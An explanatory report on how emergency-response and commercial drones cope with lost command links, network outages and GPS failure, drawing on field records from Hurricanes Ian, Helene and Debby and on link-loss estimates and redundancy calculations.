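# Autonomous flight in emergency-response and commercial drones when communications fail

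## How drones are controlled and what can be lost

A drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. A remote pilot steers it from the ground, or software steers it while the pilot supervises, and most flights mix the two. Fire services and relief agencies fly small drones to look for missing people and map damage. Companies use them to inspect roofs and power lines, survey land and deliver parcels. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drones in the United States. Its main rulebook for civil drones under 55 pounds, *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), treats the aircraft as one component of a system that also includes the ground controls and the communication links between the two.

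Those links can fail, for example when hills block them or other radio signals interfere with them. Because a pilot in a cockpit can't be cut off from the aircraft in this way, crewed aviation rarely faces the question of what an aircraft does while nobody can reach it. For drones, a common answer is that the aircraft must be autonomous. Judging that answer requires knowing which connection has failed and what "autonomous" means, but people who make the argument are often vague about both.

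### One flight and its three dependencies

Suppose a fire department wants pictures of a flooded district. The crew plans a route, then prepares the drone. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) divides a drone flight into phases and lists possible attacks on each. In the survey's preparation phase, the crew sets up the data link between the aircraft and the ground station and checks the GPS receiver, compass and height sensors. After takeoff, the pilot follows the drone's position and battery on a screen, usually with live video, and can redirect it at any moment. When it lands, someone takes out the memory card and sends the images to the people deciding where to send boats.

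That flight depended on three things outside the aircraft. The *command link* is the radio or network connection that carries the operator's commands to the drone and the drone's status back. The *network connection* is the cellular, satellite or wired service that moves data between the field, the cloud and the decision-makers. *Satellite navigation*, such as GPS, gives the autopilot its position. Any one of them can fail while the others keep working.

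For the command link, the FAA's glossary distinguishes an uplink, which carries instructions to the aircraft, from a downlink, which carries the aircraft's status. A pilot who loses only the uplink can still monitor the drone but not control it, while one who loses only the downlink can still send commands but has to guess the drone's position and battery level. If both are lost, the drone's motors still run and it still has a position fix, so it can fly to a point stored in its memory. Interference from a handheld radio may be enough to cause the loss. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) warned wildfire crews about handheld radios interfering with the controller of the Skydio X10, a small American quadcopter, and advised them to discuss radio placement and lost-link procedures in the pre-mission briefing.

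If only the network connection fails, the fire department's pilot may not notice during the flight. But the team cannot stream video to headquarters or, after landing, use the cloud service that turns thousands of photographs into a detailed map, though a laptop can make a rough one. Manzini, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Wireless Network Demands of Data Products from Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, describe drone teams that kept flying after Hurricane Ian and took their data to an emergency centre by road.

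The pilot can keep flying when the cellular network fails because the usual hand-held controller and the aircraft carry matching battery-powered radios. The signal passes directly between them, without a cell tower, fibre cable or server. However, Skydio (2024) says its direct radio generally needs a line of sight to the aircraft, and gives a maximum range of 7.5 miles, which is a manufacturer's figure. A hill or an apartment block can therefore cut the direct link even when the cellular network is working.

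Some drones use the cellular network as their command link, so a network failure cuts off the pilot as well as the data. *Link Loss (LTE)*, Lamprecht's draft emergency procedure for an aircraft commanded over LTE (the 4G cellular standard), lists signal degradation, hardware failure and server failure as possible causes of a lost link. A direct radio link does not depend on a server. Lamprecht's aircraft responds by flying home automatically, and the procedure warns that this may injure people or damage property because no pilot is in control. One draft is weak evidence about the industry, but it illustrates the risks of relying on a cellular link. Skydio's X10 can carry both kinds of radio, and the company says it switches automatically to the better one. This protects the flight unless both links fail at once.

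When only satellite navigation fails, the pilot still has full command of the aircraft, but it may no longer be able to hold its position. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes what this open-source autopilot does when a multicopter's position estimate goes bad. If the pilot is flying in a mode that normally holds position, the autopilot switches to one that holds only height, and the pilot has to counter the wind by hand. If no pilot has control, the autopilot tries to fly back to its home point, which requires a valid global position. Without one, it tries to land, which requires at least a local estimate of its movement (a camera that tracks the ground can help supply this). Without that estimate, it simply descends.

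A common remedy for a lost command link depends on satellite navigation, and a drone that loses both may come down roughly where it is, regardless of what is below. False signals can be worse than lost ones because the autopilot receives a position that looks valid and may fly the drone back to the wrong place. Civilian GPS is unencrypted, and according to Shrestha and colleagues, an attacker needs only a signal slightly stronger than the real one.

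### Lost link, in sight and out of sight

Radio links can drop out briefly, so an interruption counts as a *lost link* only once it has lasted longer than a set time. Otherwise, the drone would abandon its task and return home at every brief interruption. Under Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024), the X10 starts a timer and tries to reconnect while the pilot sees an alert. The aircraft stops and hovers if the pilot was flying it manually, but continues if it was carrying out an automated task. If the timer runs out before the link is restored, the aircraft returns as the operator configured before the flight, and lands.

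A *contingency plan* is a set of actions that the operator chooses before take-off for a specific failure. A common one is *return-to-home*, in which the drone flies back to a stored point and lands there. A *geofence* is a software boundary that the drone is meant not to cross. *Flight termination* is a more drastic measure that deliberately and usually irreversibly ends the flight, for example by cutting the motors or opening a parachute.

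Lost link is easy to confuse with "lost communications", an older term that the FAA defines as the loss of the ability to communicate by radio. An airliner's pilots can still fly it after its radio fails, but a drone's remote pilot cannot control it while the link is lost.

How much that matters depends partly on whether the pilot can see the aircraft. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines *visual line of sight* as flight in which the remote pilot keeps continuous, unaided visual contact with the aircraft, well enough to steer it clear of other aircraft, people and obstacles. A surveyor who stands on the pavement and uses a drone to inspect the roof across the street is flying this way. Any other flight, such as a delivery to a clinic on the far side of a ridge, is *beyond visual line of sight* (BVLOS). The pilot then depends on data from the aircraft or on automation,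 and the system needs another way to keep clear of traffic. One option is *detect and avoid*, in which the drone senses other aircraft and manoeuvres around them.

If the surveyor loses the command link, he can still see where the drone is going and shout to the people under it. The same failure can leave the pilot of the clinic delivery unable to control the aircraft or know what it is doing. The risk of a lost link is therefore a much stronger reason for autonomy on the delivery flight than on the survey flight.

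### From fixed automation to autonomy

Unmanned Aerial Online (2026), a trade publication, complains that drone makers use "autonomous" for everything from flying between waypoints to making mission-level decisions under unexpected pressure. Regulators have not fully tidied this up. The European Union's aviation safety agency draws the line by capability. In EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), an automatic drone flies routes that the operator has laid down before the flight, and a pilot must step in when something happens that nobody programmed for. An autonomous drone copes with "all kinds of unforeseen and unpredictable emergency situations" by itself, with the help of artificial intelligence. (Some human pilots would fail that standard.)

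The European Commission's regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) inherited the same article, but its *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* excludes an automatic return-to-home after loss of the command link. Some engineers instead follow the literal definition, which makes every drone autonomous as soon as its link drops. The British reading is more useful because a device isn't autonomous just because nobody can intervene, as with a parachute that opens automatically.

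Drones can have two kinds of autonomy. *Flight autonomy* is the drone's ability to navigate, avoid obstacles and land without commands. For example, it might find its own way around a fallen tree on the route home. *Mission autonomy* is its authority to choose what to do next, such as whether to leave one street and search another, or whether to release a load. A drone can have extensive flight autonomy without any mission autonomy.

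Four functions illustrate how much a drone's software can decide during a flight. On a pre-programmed route, it decides almost nothing. The operator sets every turn before take-off, and the drone will fly into a crane that has since gone up on the route. Return-to-home is almost as fixed, because the operator chooses both the destination and how many seconds the link must be silent before the drone heads there. Obstacle avoidance gives the software more control. It works out a path from what the sensors detect during the flight, which nobody could have planned beforehand, though the operator still chooses the destination. In a self-directed search, the software also chooses where to go, because it decides where to look next.

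The further along this range a function is, the less the operator can predict before take-off where the aircraft will be ten minutes later. One drone can also combine functions from different points on the range. In the return that Skydio describes, the destination is fixed, but the aircraft plans its path around its surroundings. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing the whole drone called "automatic" or "autonomous". Losing the link does not move a drone along the range, because the drone still has the same functions it had before the link dropped.

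### What follows from losing contact

Early arguments for using autonomous drones in disasters drew on the military case for them. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone. Iranian accounts said hackers had broken into its communications, cut it off from its pilot and landed it intact. Interest grew in military drones that could fly without a communications link. Disaster-relief researchers argued that such aircraft should likewise be most valuable where a catastrophe has left responders in an information blackout.

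The parallel between the drone's capture and an information blackout among responders is weaker than it looks. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the capture to jamming and false GPS signals. Their one sentence of background hardly settles what happened, but if they are right, the drone was misled about its position, and more independence from its pilot would not have helped. An information blackout is primarily a failure of the network connection. A drone on a direct radio can survive that failure with its pilot in full control. Manzini and colleagues conclude that drone control should not rely on the internet during a disaster, though they note that this is outside the scope of their study. Their conclusion is at least as good a reason to buy a direct radio as to buy autonomy.

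Without the military example, the argument comes in three strengths.

A drone that loses its command link must follow behaviour decided in advance, because no new command can reach it. Under the FAA's definition, a drone with a lost link "will perform a predictable or planned maneuver". Even a badly configured drone acts on a setting that somebody chose or left unchanged. In PX4, a drone keeps flying on the last stick position it received until its timeout expires, and the response to a lost link can even be set to "disabled", which is probably a poor choice. The FAA makes the pilot responsible for choosing a better setting, since Part 107 requires that the aircraft pose no undue hazard after a loss of control "for any reason".

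This first claim is secure, and it buys very little autonomy. Landing on the spot satisfies it. So does a parachute.

A stronger version is that the drone should be able to finish its task without contact. The meaning of "lost link" doesn't imply this, since the drone could also return home and set off again later. Finishing the task doesn't always take much intelligence. PX4 lets operators choose flight modes in which the software ignores a lost data link, and a drone on a fixed survey grid can then continue along its lines. But the pilot can no longer step in, an ability EASA calls essential for this kind of drone. Unless the ground and airspace are empty enough for that not to matter, the software has to take over part of the pilot's job. Such a flight is also hard to classify legally. The CAA exempts pre-programmed emergency procedures from the autonomous category and describes automatic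 flight as flight in which the pilot can still intervene, and a survey that continues out of contact seems to be neither an emergency procedure nor automatic flight.

Whether it is worth equipping a drone to finish its task without a link depends on how often links drop and for how long, how much harm an interruption does, and whether a better radio would be cheaper. An hour's delay is a nuisance for a parcel delivery but may be fatal in a search. The amount of research on lost links does not answer these questions. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 458 papers and found network disconnection to be the leading threat, with 330 mentions. But the survey searched specifically for work on networks and computing systems, and left out studies mainly about cybersecurity. The number of mentions also does not measure how often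 failures happen in flight.

The strongest version of the argument holds that a drone out of contact should choose its own task. The premise supports this version least, because losing contact does not cancel the operator's last instruction. For example, the fire department's drone might be out of contact and halfway down a street it was sent to check when its camera picks up people on a roof two blocks away. Perhaps it should go to them, but a boat may already be on its way to that roof, and nobody else may be checking the street. The crew on the ground may well know, but the drone cannot ask them. Supporters of this version have to show that software choosing without that information would still do better than following its last instruction. Some choices, such as whether to drop a load near people, may be ones that no operator should hand over to software.

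## What communication failures have done to drone work in disasters

Some of the most detailed field records of connection failures in disasters and their effects come from researchers at Texas A&M University and Florida State University, who work with Florida's state drone task force. They have described what happened to the task force's data at three hurricanes and to its aircraft at one of them.

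### Hurricane Ian

Hurricane Ian hit the south-west coast of Florida on 28 September 2022, and the task force started flying the next day. In *Quantitative Data Analysis*, Manzini, Murphy and Merrick (2023) counted 281 flights over one week for 44 missions, using ten models of drone. They call this the largest documented use of small drones in a disaster to that point. Most of the flights (223) were quick surveys of damage and access routes. In another 47, crews sent drones into wrecked buildings, or up to their doorways, to look for victims. Ten flights searched a wider area for missing people, and one gave responders a live view from above.

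The first four days, when information is most likely to save lives, produced 636 GB of imagery from 34 missions. (One squad handed in its data twice, so the true total is somewhat lower.)

| Day | Squads | Flights | Data | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 4 | 15 | 46 GB | Video of bridges and major roads |
| 30 September | 5 | 27 | 47 GB | Video of homes and businesses, first mapping |
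| 1 October | 9 | 121 | 369 GB | Mapping and damage assessment |
| 2 October | 9 | 52 | 174 GB | Mostly mapping |

The teams had brought six wireless hotspots: two Starlink satellite kits, two devices on FirstNet (a cellular service for American emergency responders), and two personal phones on AT&T and Verizon. In their study of the network, Manzini and colleagues report that the teams had more data than all of these could carry. The data managers tried driving to a university 40 minutes away, but its wireless network was also too slow. They ended up driving every night to the Collier County emergency operations centre, the nearest agency with a working wired connection.

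Some service existed, but it was too slow for uploads, which were nearly all the teams needed it for. They also needed to upload in bursts, because images stay on the drone's memory card until it lands, and most squads returned to base in the late afternoon with a whole day's work. At least once a day, the squads collected data faster than the best upload speed anyone had measured. A good hotspot at the base would not have helped squads in the field, since half of the data came from about 12 miles away or more, and a few missions went as far as 70 miles.

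Manzini and colleagues took speed measurements when they had time, and none on the first day. The study is therefore good evidence that uploads fell short, but weaker evidence of how fast the network recovered.

In the flight record, a typical mission produced about 8 GB of data and a very large one about 60 GB, and squads often worked an hour's drive from base. Manzini and colleagues calculate that, to be reliably faster than driving the data back, a connection should carry about 8 GB an hour (17.8 megabits per second), and ideally 60 GB an hour (133.3 megabits per second). A slower connection can still carry a dozen well-chosen photographs, provided that somebody in the field has time to choose them.

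These failures caused delays. The task force had to decide which images to send first, and the agencies that had asked for the others had to wait. Neither study quantifies the harm.

Drones kept flying despite the communication failures. DJI models made 239 of the 281 flights, and small drones like these normally take commands by direct radio. This is consistent with Manzini and colleagues' advice to keep drone control off the internet, though they did not compare these drones with ones controlled over a network.

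The task force did lose two aircraft. A DJI Mavic Pro lost power while mapping Fort Myers Beach, and conditions on the ground kept the crew from recovering it. The cause of the power failure is therefore unknown, and the images were lost. A Skydio X2E hit an overhead obstacle while searching inside a building, and the crew recovered it with minor damage.

The researchers attribute neither loss to a lost link. I would not lean too hard on that for the Mavic, 

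since a dead aircraft and a dead link can look alike from the ground if nobody sees the aircraft fall. On the other hand, a drone that has lost only its link would normally have flown home.

The other failures had nothing to do with communications. A software fault tilted one drone's camera by about 45 degrees and spoiled two mapping missions. One squad surveyed the Fort Myers pier without being assigned to. Another tried to map a residential area without knowing how, flying by hand and shooting video instead of overhead stills, so none of its footage could be used for a map. Training is the obvious remedy for both operator errors. A pre-programmed survey grid would also have prevented the mapping error, but it would have been just as useful with communications working.

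### Hurricane Helene and the Asheville account

Hurricane Helene made landfall in Florida on 26 September 2024 and then flooded the mountains of western North Carolina. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects outage reports from carriers after such storms. Its *Communications Status Report for Areas Impacted by Hurricane Helene* (2024) listed 1,034 of 1,556 cell sites (66.4%) in the affected North Carolina counties as out of service on the morning of 29 September, down from 74.3% the day before. In Buncombe County, which includes Asheville, 359 of 452 sites were out.

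Very few of those sites were damaged. The carriers attributed five of the North Carolina outages to damage, 493 to a loss of power, and 509 to "transport", the connection between a cell site and the rest of the network. A drone that takes its commands through a tower can therefore lose contact even when the tower is undamaged and its generator is running.

Repairs took days. On 1 October, 48.7% of the North Carolina sites were still out, including 61.8% of those in Buncombe County, according to the FCC. A week after the storm, carriers had repaired sites in many counties, but outages persisted in some (Congressional Research Service, 2024). For planning, comparing individual counties is more reliable than comparing the headline figures for the whole disaster area. The headline figure rose from 9.1% on 29 September to 21.7% on 1 October, but the FCC had stopped counting many counties in Florida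 and Georgia in between.

*Lessons from Hurricane Helene* (McNabb, 2025) reports a conference talk by Captain Brandon Moore of the Asheville police, whose department flew drones during the disaster. Cellular and fibre connections were down, the radio systems were failing, and memory cards became the only way to move data. Sharing anything in real time was nearly impossible without Starlink or a similar satellite service. Even so, 13 teams from four states made more than 850 flights. Agencies kept asking for new surveys of places that the teams had already covered, possibly because data was being shared poorly, though McNabb does not say so.

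Skydio staff installed Starlink systems, and Paladin provided remote flight support from Houston for three days. A backup network can therefore restore some remote drone work during a disaster. The account comes from the trade press and credits vendors generously, but its main claim about the networks matches the FCC's figures.

Asheville was an unusually bad case. According to Wireless Estimator's *Southeast is still reeling from Helene’s impact* (2024), an industry news report, the number of dead cell sites had fallen from 4,562 to just over 2,500 but was still twice that of recent hurricanes. Drone teams in other disasters have had fewer communication problems. ASSURE's *Disaster Preparedness and Emergency Response Phase III* (2025), from a university consortium that does research for the FAA, describes the University of Vermont's flights after floods in July 2024. The team could upload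 images to a cloud service for several people to process while others kept flying, although slow wifi limited what it could do in the field.

### A day's delay and a map too coarse for the software

A slow upload matters more when software has to process the images before people can use them. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which Texas A&M ran for Florida after Hurricane Debby in August 2024 and again after Helene. The system adds the outlines of known buildings to a map stitched together from drone photographs, then labels the damage to each building. The computers and their operators were far from the disaster, so the images had to reach them before the analysis could start.

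There were only three drone maps, one from Hurricane Debby and two from Hurricane Helene. Each time, the researchers had to wait about a day after hearing that data existed before they could use it. They attribute the delays to limited Starlink and FirstNet connections and to the crews' other duties, which took priority over sending files. Someone carried one of the Helene maps to the emergency managers by hand, and the researchers could not run their software on it until the field teams had gone home.

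Storm damage to the network only partly explains these delays. The researchers also waited about a day for images from Pennsylvania, where a crewed aircraft had photographed flooding from Debby's remnants. That delay came from downloading 456 GB through a web browser.

The FCC's county figures also suggest that a rural network can have most of its cell sites running and still be too weak to carry a drone team's files, so an outage map is a poor guide to whether a team will be able to upload. Drones photographed Mayo, in Lafayette County, and Dekle Beach, in Taylor County, for the Helene maps on 27 and 28 September. On 29 September the FCC listed one of Lafayette's 20 cell sites and five of Taylor's 46 as out of service. Service may have been worse on the days of the flights, and the FCC warns that the number of dead sites does not translate directly into lost service.

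To save time, the team shrank the Dekle Beach map to 15 MB before sending it, at about 25 cm per pixel. The full map of Mayo was about 7 GB, at less than 2 cm per pixel. A person could still make out a partly collapsed building in the smaller Dekle Beach map, but the software performed much worse. When the researchers later obtained the full images and reran the model, the new damage labels differed from the old ones for 82.6% of the buildings. They had already judged the first set invalid and withheld it, so emergency managers got no automated assessment of Dekle Beach during the response.

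The 82.6% figure comes from one small place, where the team corrected the outlines of 46 buildings, so it amounts to 38 buildings. It measures how often two runs of a model disagreed, so it doesn't show how often either was right. On the same map, badly placed building outlines alone changed 39.1% of the labels, with no network involved. Still, the case shows that shrinking an image to fit a slow connection can make it unusable for software while leaving it usable for people.

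### Processing the images near the drone

Manzini, Perali and colleagues recommend that drone teams take computers with graphics processors into the field, so that they can run the damage model there when they cannot transmit the images. This could save a lot of time. A companion paper, *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025), reports that the model assessed 415 buildings across the two hurricanes in about 18 minutes. The output can be a list of addresses with damage labels, which is small enough to send over a poor connection.

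The researchers estimate that decisions could come at least a day earlier, but they call this theoretical and have not yet measured any effect on a response. The model is also far from reliable. On disasters it had not seen in training, its best score was 0.511, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labelling scores 0.175. A person checked every result before it went out, and a field team would have to find someone to do the same. Faster processing can also shift the delay to a later step. During Debby, the drone operation had access to one mapping specialist at an emergency centre, who was soon overloaded, and the researchers had to add spreadsheets and PDF files for managers who could not open the map formats.

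*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) reports on CURSE'26, an exercise that tested the whole path from drone imagery to decision on a larger scale. The paper describes wireless service after disasters as severely degraded or absent, but its detailed example is Hurricane Ian again, so it adds little independent evidence. It identifies only one other damage-assessment system for drone images that has been used operationally, which processed four maps of the 2024 flash floods in Valencia, Spain. Those maps show that the method has spread beyond the United States, but they are not evidence about radio links. The exercise also does not show how command links fared in the real disasters of 2025 and 2026.

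The field records make a strong case for drone teams that can fly, process images and hand over results without a network. Teams can do this with no more flight autonomy than they have now and no mission autonomy. A pilot can fly the aircraft by hand while a computer in the back of a truck processes the images.

### Whether any flight failed for want of autonomy

The evidence that flights failed because the drone could not act alone is much weaker. The best candidate from Hurricane Ian is the Skydio drone that hit something indoors. Inside a building, the crew cannot see the drone and satellite positioning is weak, so better obstacle avoidance might well have prevented the collision. This supports flight autonomy, but the drone would have needed it indoors even if the storm had left every cell tower working.

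In Vermont, the problem was closer to one of communications. After more floods at the end of July 2024, the university's team made about 40 flights over washed-out roads and landslides. ASSURE reports that terrain and poor access could make it hard to keep the drone in sight and to hold the command link. This could limit operations until the team found a better place to stand or had permission to fly beyond visual line of sight. Surveys with lidar, a laser scanner that measures the shape of the ground, suffered more because the drone has to fly lower. Software that copes with a lost link would solve only part of this problem, because it does not by itself give the team permission to fly out of sight.

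Satellite navigation caused little trouble in these cases. In the Vermont floods of July 2023, water damage disabled several ground reference stations, which refine a drone's satellite position to make maps more accurate. A drone can fly without them, and the team can correct the positions afterwards, so the main effect was extra processing time.

The records could make lost links look rarer or less harmful than they are. A list of failures is unlikely to include a link that drops for a few seconds, or a drone that flies home by itself and takes off again. The Ian, Debby and Helene studies do not count such events. The Asheville account mentions no crash after a lost link, but it is a conference talk and may not mention every crash. ASSURE found very little comprehensive data on how responders use drones in real disasters, and noted that responders' lessons often go unpublished.

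The number of flights is also small. If a failed link caused the loss of the aircraft on one flight in 200, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no such loss in 281 similar flights.

The largest gap in the record is the flights that nobody attempted. The Ian squads flew only between sunrise and sunset, and travelled by road or helicopter to the places they surveyed. None of their 44 missions was a delivery. If a village lay behind a ridge with its road washed out, and no crew could get close enough to control a drone there, nobody would fly and there would be no failure to record. Supporters of autonomy can fairly say that a record of completed flights is biased against them.

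They would still have to show that those missing flights needed autonomy. Some may instead have needed a radio relay, legal permission, a spare crew or a boat. ASSURE suggests that agencies count vehicle failures and operational failures for each type of drone. To settle this question, agencies would also have to log each request they turned down and why.

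## Estimating link loss and deciding whether better communications would suffice

The field records do not show how often command links drop in disasters, so an operator planning a flight has to estimate the rate. Signal strength is a sensible place to start, because a receiver stops working when too little power reaches it.

### The signal margin on a planned route

Radio signals spread out as they travel. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. With nothing in the way, the formula is:

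path loss (dB) = 20 log₁₀(distance in km) + 20 log₁₀(frequency in MHz) + 32.4

Many drone controllers use 2.4 GHz, or 2,400 MHz, which makes the frequency term 67.6. At 1 km the distance term is zero and the loss is 100 dB. At 5 km the distance term is 14, so the loss is 114 dB. Each doubling of the distance adds 6 dB.

Whether 114 dB is too much depends on the radio. Suppose a controller transmits at 100 milliwatts, or 20 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), and the antenna at each end adds 2 dB. The drone then receives −76 dBm at 1 km and −90 dBm at 5 km. The NASA study *Initial Approach to Collect Small Unmanned Aircraft System Off-nominal Operational Situations Data* treats −90 dBm as a typical limit for a drone's receiver, so this radio would have 14 dB to spare at 1 km and none at 5 km. *A Communication Link Reliability Study for Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* describes a program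 that uses the same physics to estimate the chance of a working link for a whole flight plan.

Signal loss over real terrain is usually greater than the formula predicts. At 2.4 GHz, signals bend only slightly around hills and buildings, and leaves absorb part of them. The signal also needs clear space around the direct line. Halfway along a 5 km path, the most important part of that space has a radius of about 12 metres, so a ridge that the pilot can see over may still weaken the link. Reflections from the ground or water can cancel part of the direct signal, and the drone's body may obstruct its antenna during a turn.

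A planner can draw the line of sight from the controller to each part of the route on a terrain map, then reserve some margin for signal losses the map doesn't show. Reserving 14 dB would cut the example radio's planning range from 5 km to 1 km. Logging signal strength on a test flight gives a better estimate. Shalkhauser, Ishac and colleagues flew NASA's prototype control radios over hills, open water and a city, recording signal strength and lost data frames. A drone team can do the same on a small scale along its own routes.

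### Interference, jamming and handover

A strong signal can still fail if the receiver picks up a stronger one from another source. Most drones use unlicensed radio bands, and no band is set aside for drones, according to *Autonomous Aerial Drones Connecting Public Safety*, a paper by Sheh, Harriss and Geappen linked to the US standards institute NIST. Rescue crews compete with the public's wifi and with each other. CAP Drone Wiki's *Lost Link*, a guide for drone crews, advises 50 MHz of separation between certain aircraft that share a band. The 2.4 GHz band is only about 80 MHz wide, so it has room for two such aircraft at that spacing.

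A jammer has an advantage when it is closer to the drone than the pilot is. If the jammer and the controller transmit at the same power, but the jammer is 500 metres from the drone and the controller is 5 km away, the jammer's signal arrives 20 dB stronger, or a hundred times as powerful. Radios that hop between frequencies can avoid narrowband interference, but a jammer that covers the whole band is harder to counter.

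Cellular links add another problem, because the network has to hand a moving device over between cells. In *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) flew a Verizon modem and a Starlink Mini satellite terminal over semi-rural land in the United States. They counted 217 handovers in one hour-long test. The rate rose from about two a minute near the ground to seven a minute at roughly 80 to 130 metres, even though the signal was 15 to 20 dB stronger there. With no hills or trees blocking the signal, the modem could pick up a dozen cells, some of them 5 to 10 km away, and the network kept switching it between them.

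This is one flight on one network, but *Mobile-Network Connected Drones* (2018) had already traced drones' higher rate of radio link failures to the pattern of cells they connect to in the air. A phone check at the take-off point is therefore a poor guide to coverage along the route. GSMA's *Aerial Connectivity Joint Activity* (2022), from the mobile industry, calls for test flights that measure both the radio signal and the command traffic, in surroundings that match the intended use.

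Software can estimate signal strength in some places that test flights didn't measure. Chintareddy and colleagues trained models to predict it at a height left out of the training data, and the better models were off by about 4 dB on average. That is accurate enough for a route with 14 dB to spare, but not for one with 3 dB.

### How often links drop

The United States has no reliable national figure for how often drones lose their communications link. The FAA collects reports of abnormal events from the state, local and tribal governments in its BEYOND programme, but describes these reports as "not statistical in nature". Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports a recommendation that the agency combine the flight data spread across several of its programmes and offices.

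The available figures come from test campaigns that each counted something different. The NASA study covers flights at six American test sites in 2017. Two 2022 reports from Skyward, Verizon's drone business, cover a combined 202 flight hours, one for the autumn of 2021 and the other for the following winter.

| Campaign | Denominator | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | 47 operations with signal data | Signal at or below −90 dBm for more than 10 seconds | 4 operations (8.5%) |
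| Skyward, autumn | 37 hours, 61 flights (53 with data) | Less than a "full" command connection | 0.91% of the time |
| Skyward, winter | 165 hours, 274 flights (244 with data) | Less than a "full" command connection | 1.78% of the time |
| Chintareddy and colleagues, cellular | 5,159 data packets | Packet did not arrive | 29 packets (0.56%) |
| Chintareddy and colleagues, Starlink | 3,627 data packets | Packet did not arrive | 25 packets (0.69%) |

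The NASA figure comes closest to a rate of lost links per flight, but it is imprecise. With only 47 operations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. Another 71 operations supplied no signal data at all, and Jung and colleagues suspect that some of those operators were not monitoring their links. If careless monitoring goes with poor links, 8.5% is too low. The drones were also only 0.7 to 1.3 km from their ground stations, mostly over open land. Even at the far end of that range, the example radio would have about 12 dB to spare, so distance alone may not explain the four losses. (The radios in the campaign varied, and some may have been weaker.)

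The other rows are less informative about lost links. A connection that is less than "full" may still carry commands. Twenty-nine missing packets would hardly matter if scattered across several flights, but 29 consecutive losses could make a drone return home.

Manzini and colleagues attributed neither of the Hurricane Ian losses to a lost link, but that does not show how often links dropped. If every drone in a fleet returned safely whenever it lost its link, lost links would cause none of the fleet's accidents, even if links dropped often.

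Any rate of link loss also depends on how long an interruption must last before the lost-link timer expires. For large uncrewed aircraft, *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures* (Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues) cites an international working paper that allows 30 seconds near an airport and four minutes elsewhere. A small drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 3.6 km in four minutes. NASA's 10-second limit would count many interruptions that a four-minute limit would not.

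Once a programme knows how often its own lost-link timer expires per flight hour, it can multiply that rate by its planned flight hours to estimate the number of losses. For example, at 0.02 losses per flight hour, 2,000 half-hour flights would produce about 20 lost links in 1,000 flight hours, or one in every hundred flights. If the drone's planned response works 99 times in 100, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that it will fail at least once during the programme.

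At NASA's rate per operation, the same 2,000 flights would produce about 170 lost links, and the expected number of failed responses would rise to 1.7. Neither input is reliable enough for a safety case, and a few months of the operator's own logs, with the timer setting recorded, would be more useful than either.

### Two links and the causes they share

The obvious remedy for an unreliable link is to add a second one. Suppose each link is unavailable 1% of the time, roughly in line with Skyward's figures. This could mean an 18-second gap in every half-hour flight, or one flight in a hundred with no link at all. If the two links fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). Over 1,000 flight hours, the second link would reduce the time without a connection from ten hours to six minutes.

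If a tenth of each link's failures have a cause that also takes out the other link, the shared failures last for 0.1% of the time. The remaining 0.9% on each link still overlaps by chance, which adds 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%. Both links are then down together about 0.11% of the time, which is roughly 65 minutes in 1,000 hours and eleven times the figure for independent failures. A third link exposed to the same shared causes would reduce this only to about 0.10%.

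The cause of each failure therefore matters more than the number of radios. *Drone delivery* (2021) proposes fitting a drone with modems for several mobile operators. Their masts in a city stand in different places, so a dead spot for one operator is less likely to be a dead spot for all. The extra modems add a little weight and use very little power compared with the motors. This is a sensible remedy for patchy coverage, but it helps much less when a whole district loses electricity.

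Disasters produce that kind of failure. A storm can cut the power to every mast in a valley and break the fibre line that several operators rent, while everyone who still has a signal tries to use it at once. After Hurricane Maria, more than 95% of Puerto Rico's cell sites were out of service at the worst point, according to *Dynamic Active Fleet Sizing of Heterogeneous UAV Relays for Post-Disaster Communication Networks* (Choi and Li, 2026). During the 2023 wildfires on Maui, all 21 sites serving six badly affected communities were out, so carrying SIM cards from three operators instead of one would not have helped a drone there.

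Some shared causes of failure are on the aircraft or in administrative arrangements. Two modems may run off one battery connector or depend on the same flight computer. Sheh and colleagues point out that a login code sent to a mobile phone is a poor way to unlock a drone meant to help restore mobile service. Before buying a second link, a programme should list what each link needs to work, including power, masts, cloud accounts and a view of the sky, and treat anything that both links need as a shared cause of failure.

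On that test, a direct radio and a satellite terminal make a better pair than two cellular modems. *Reliability and Delay Analysis of 3-Dimensional Networks with Multi-Connectivity* (2023) models combinations of satellite, high-altitude and cellular links, including failures in the lines that connect the masts to the rest of the network. Such a model can compare designs, but how often two links fail together in a particular valley has to be measured. NASA had operators at four test sites fit small drones with two command links and try manoeuvre commands over them. Programmes that run a similar trial should log both links against the same clock, because separate averages don't show how often the links failed at the same time.

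### Delay as partial loss

A working link can still be too slow to steer by. With a one-second delay, a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres before a correction reaches it. The video the pilot sees is also delayed, and the pilot takes time to react to it.

In the flights by Chintareddy and colleagues, about 80% of cellular round trips took less than 150 milliseconds. A drone at that speed covers a little over 2 metres in that time. Handovers shortened the delay slightly more often than they lengthened it, but the worst one added 275 milliseconds, during which the drone would travel another 4 metres. Starlink was faster, with 95% of round trips under 50 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time needed to compress and display video.

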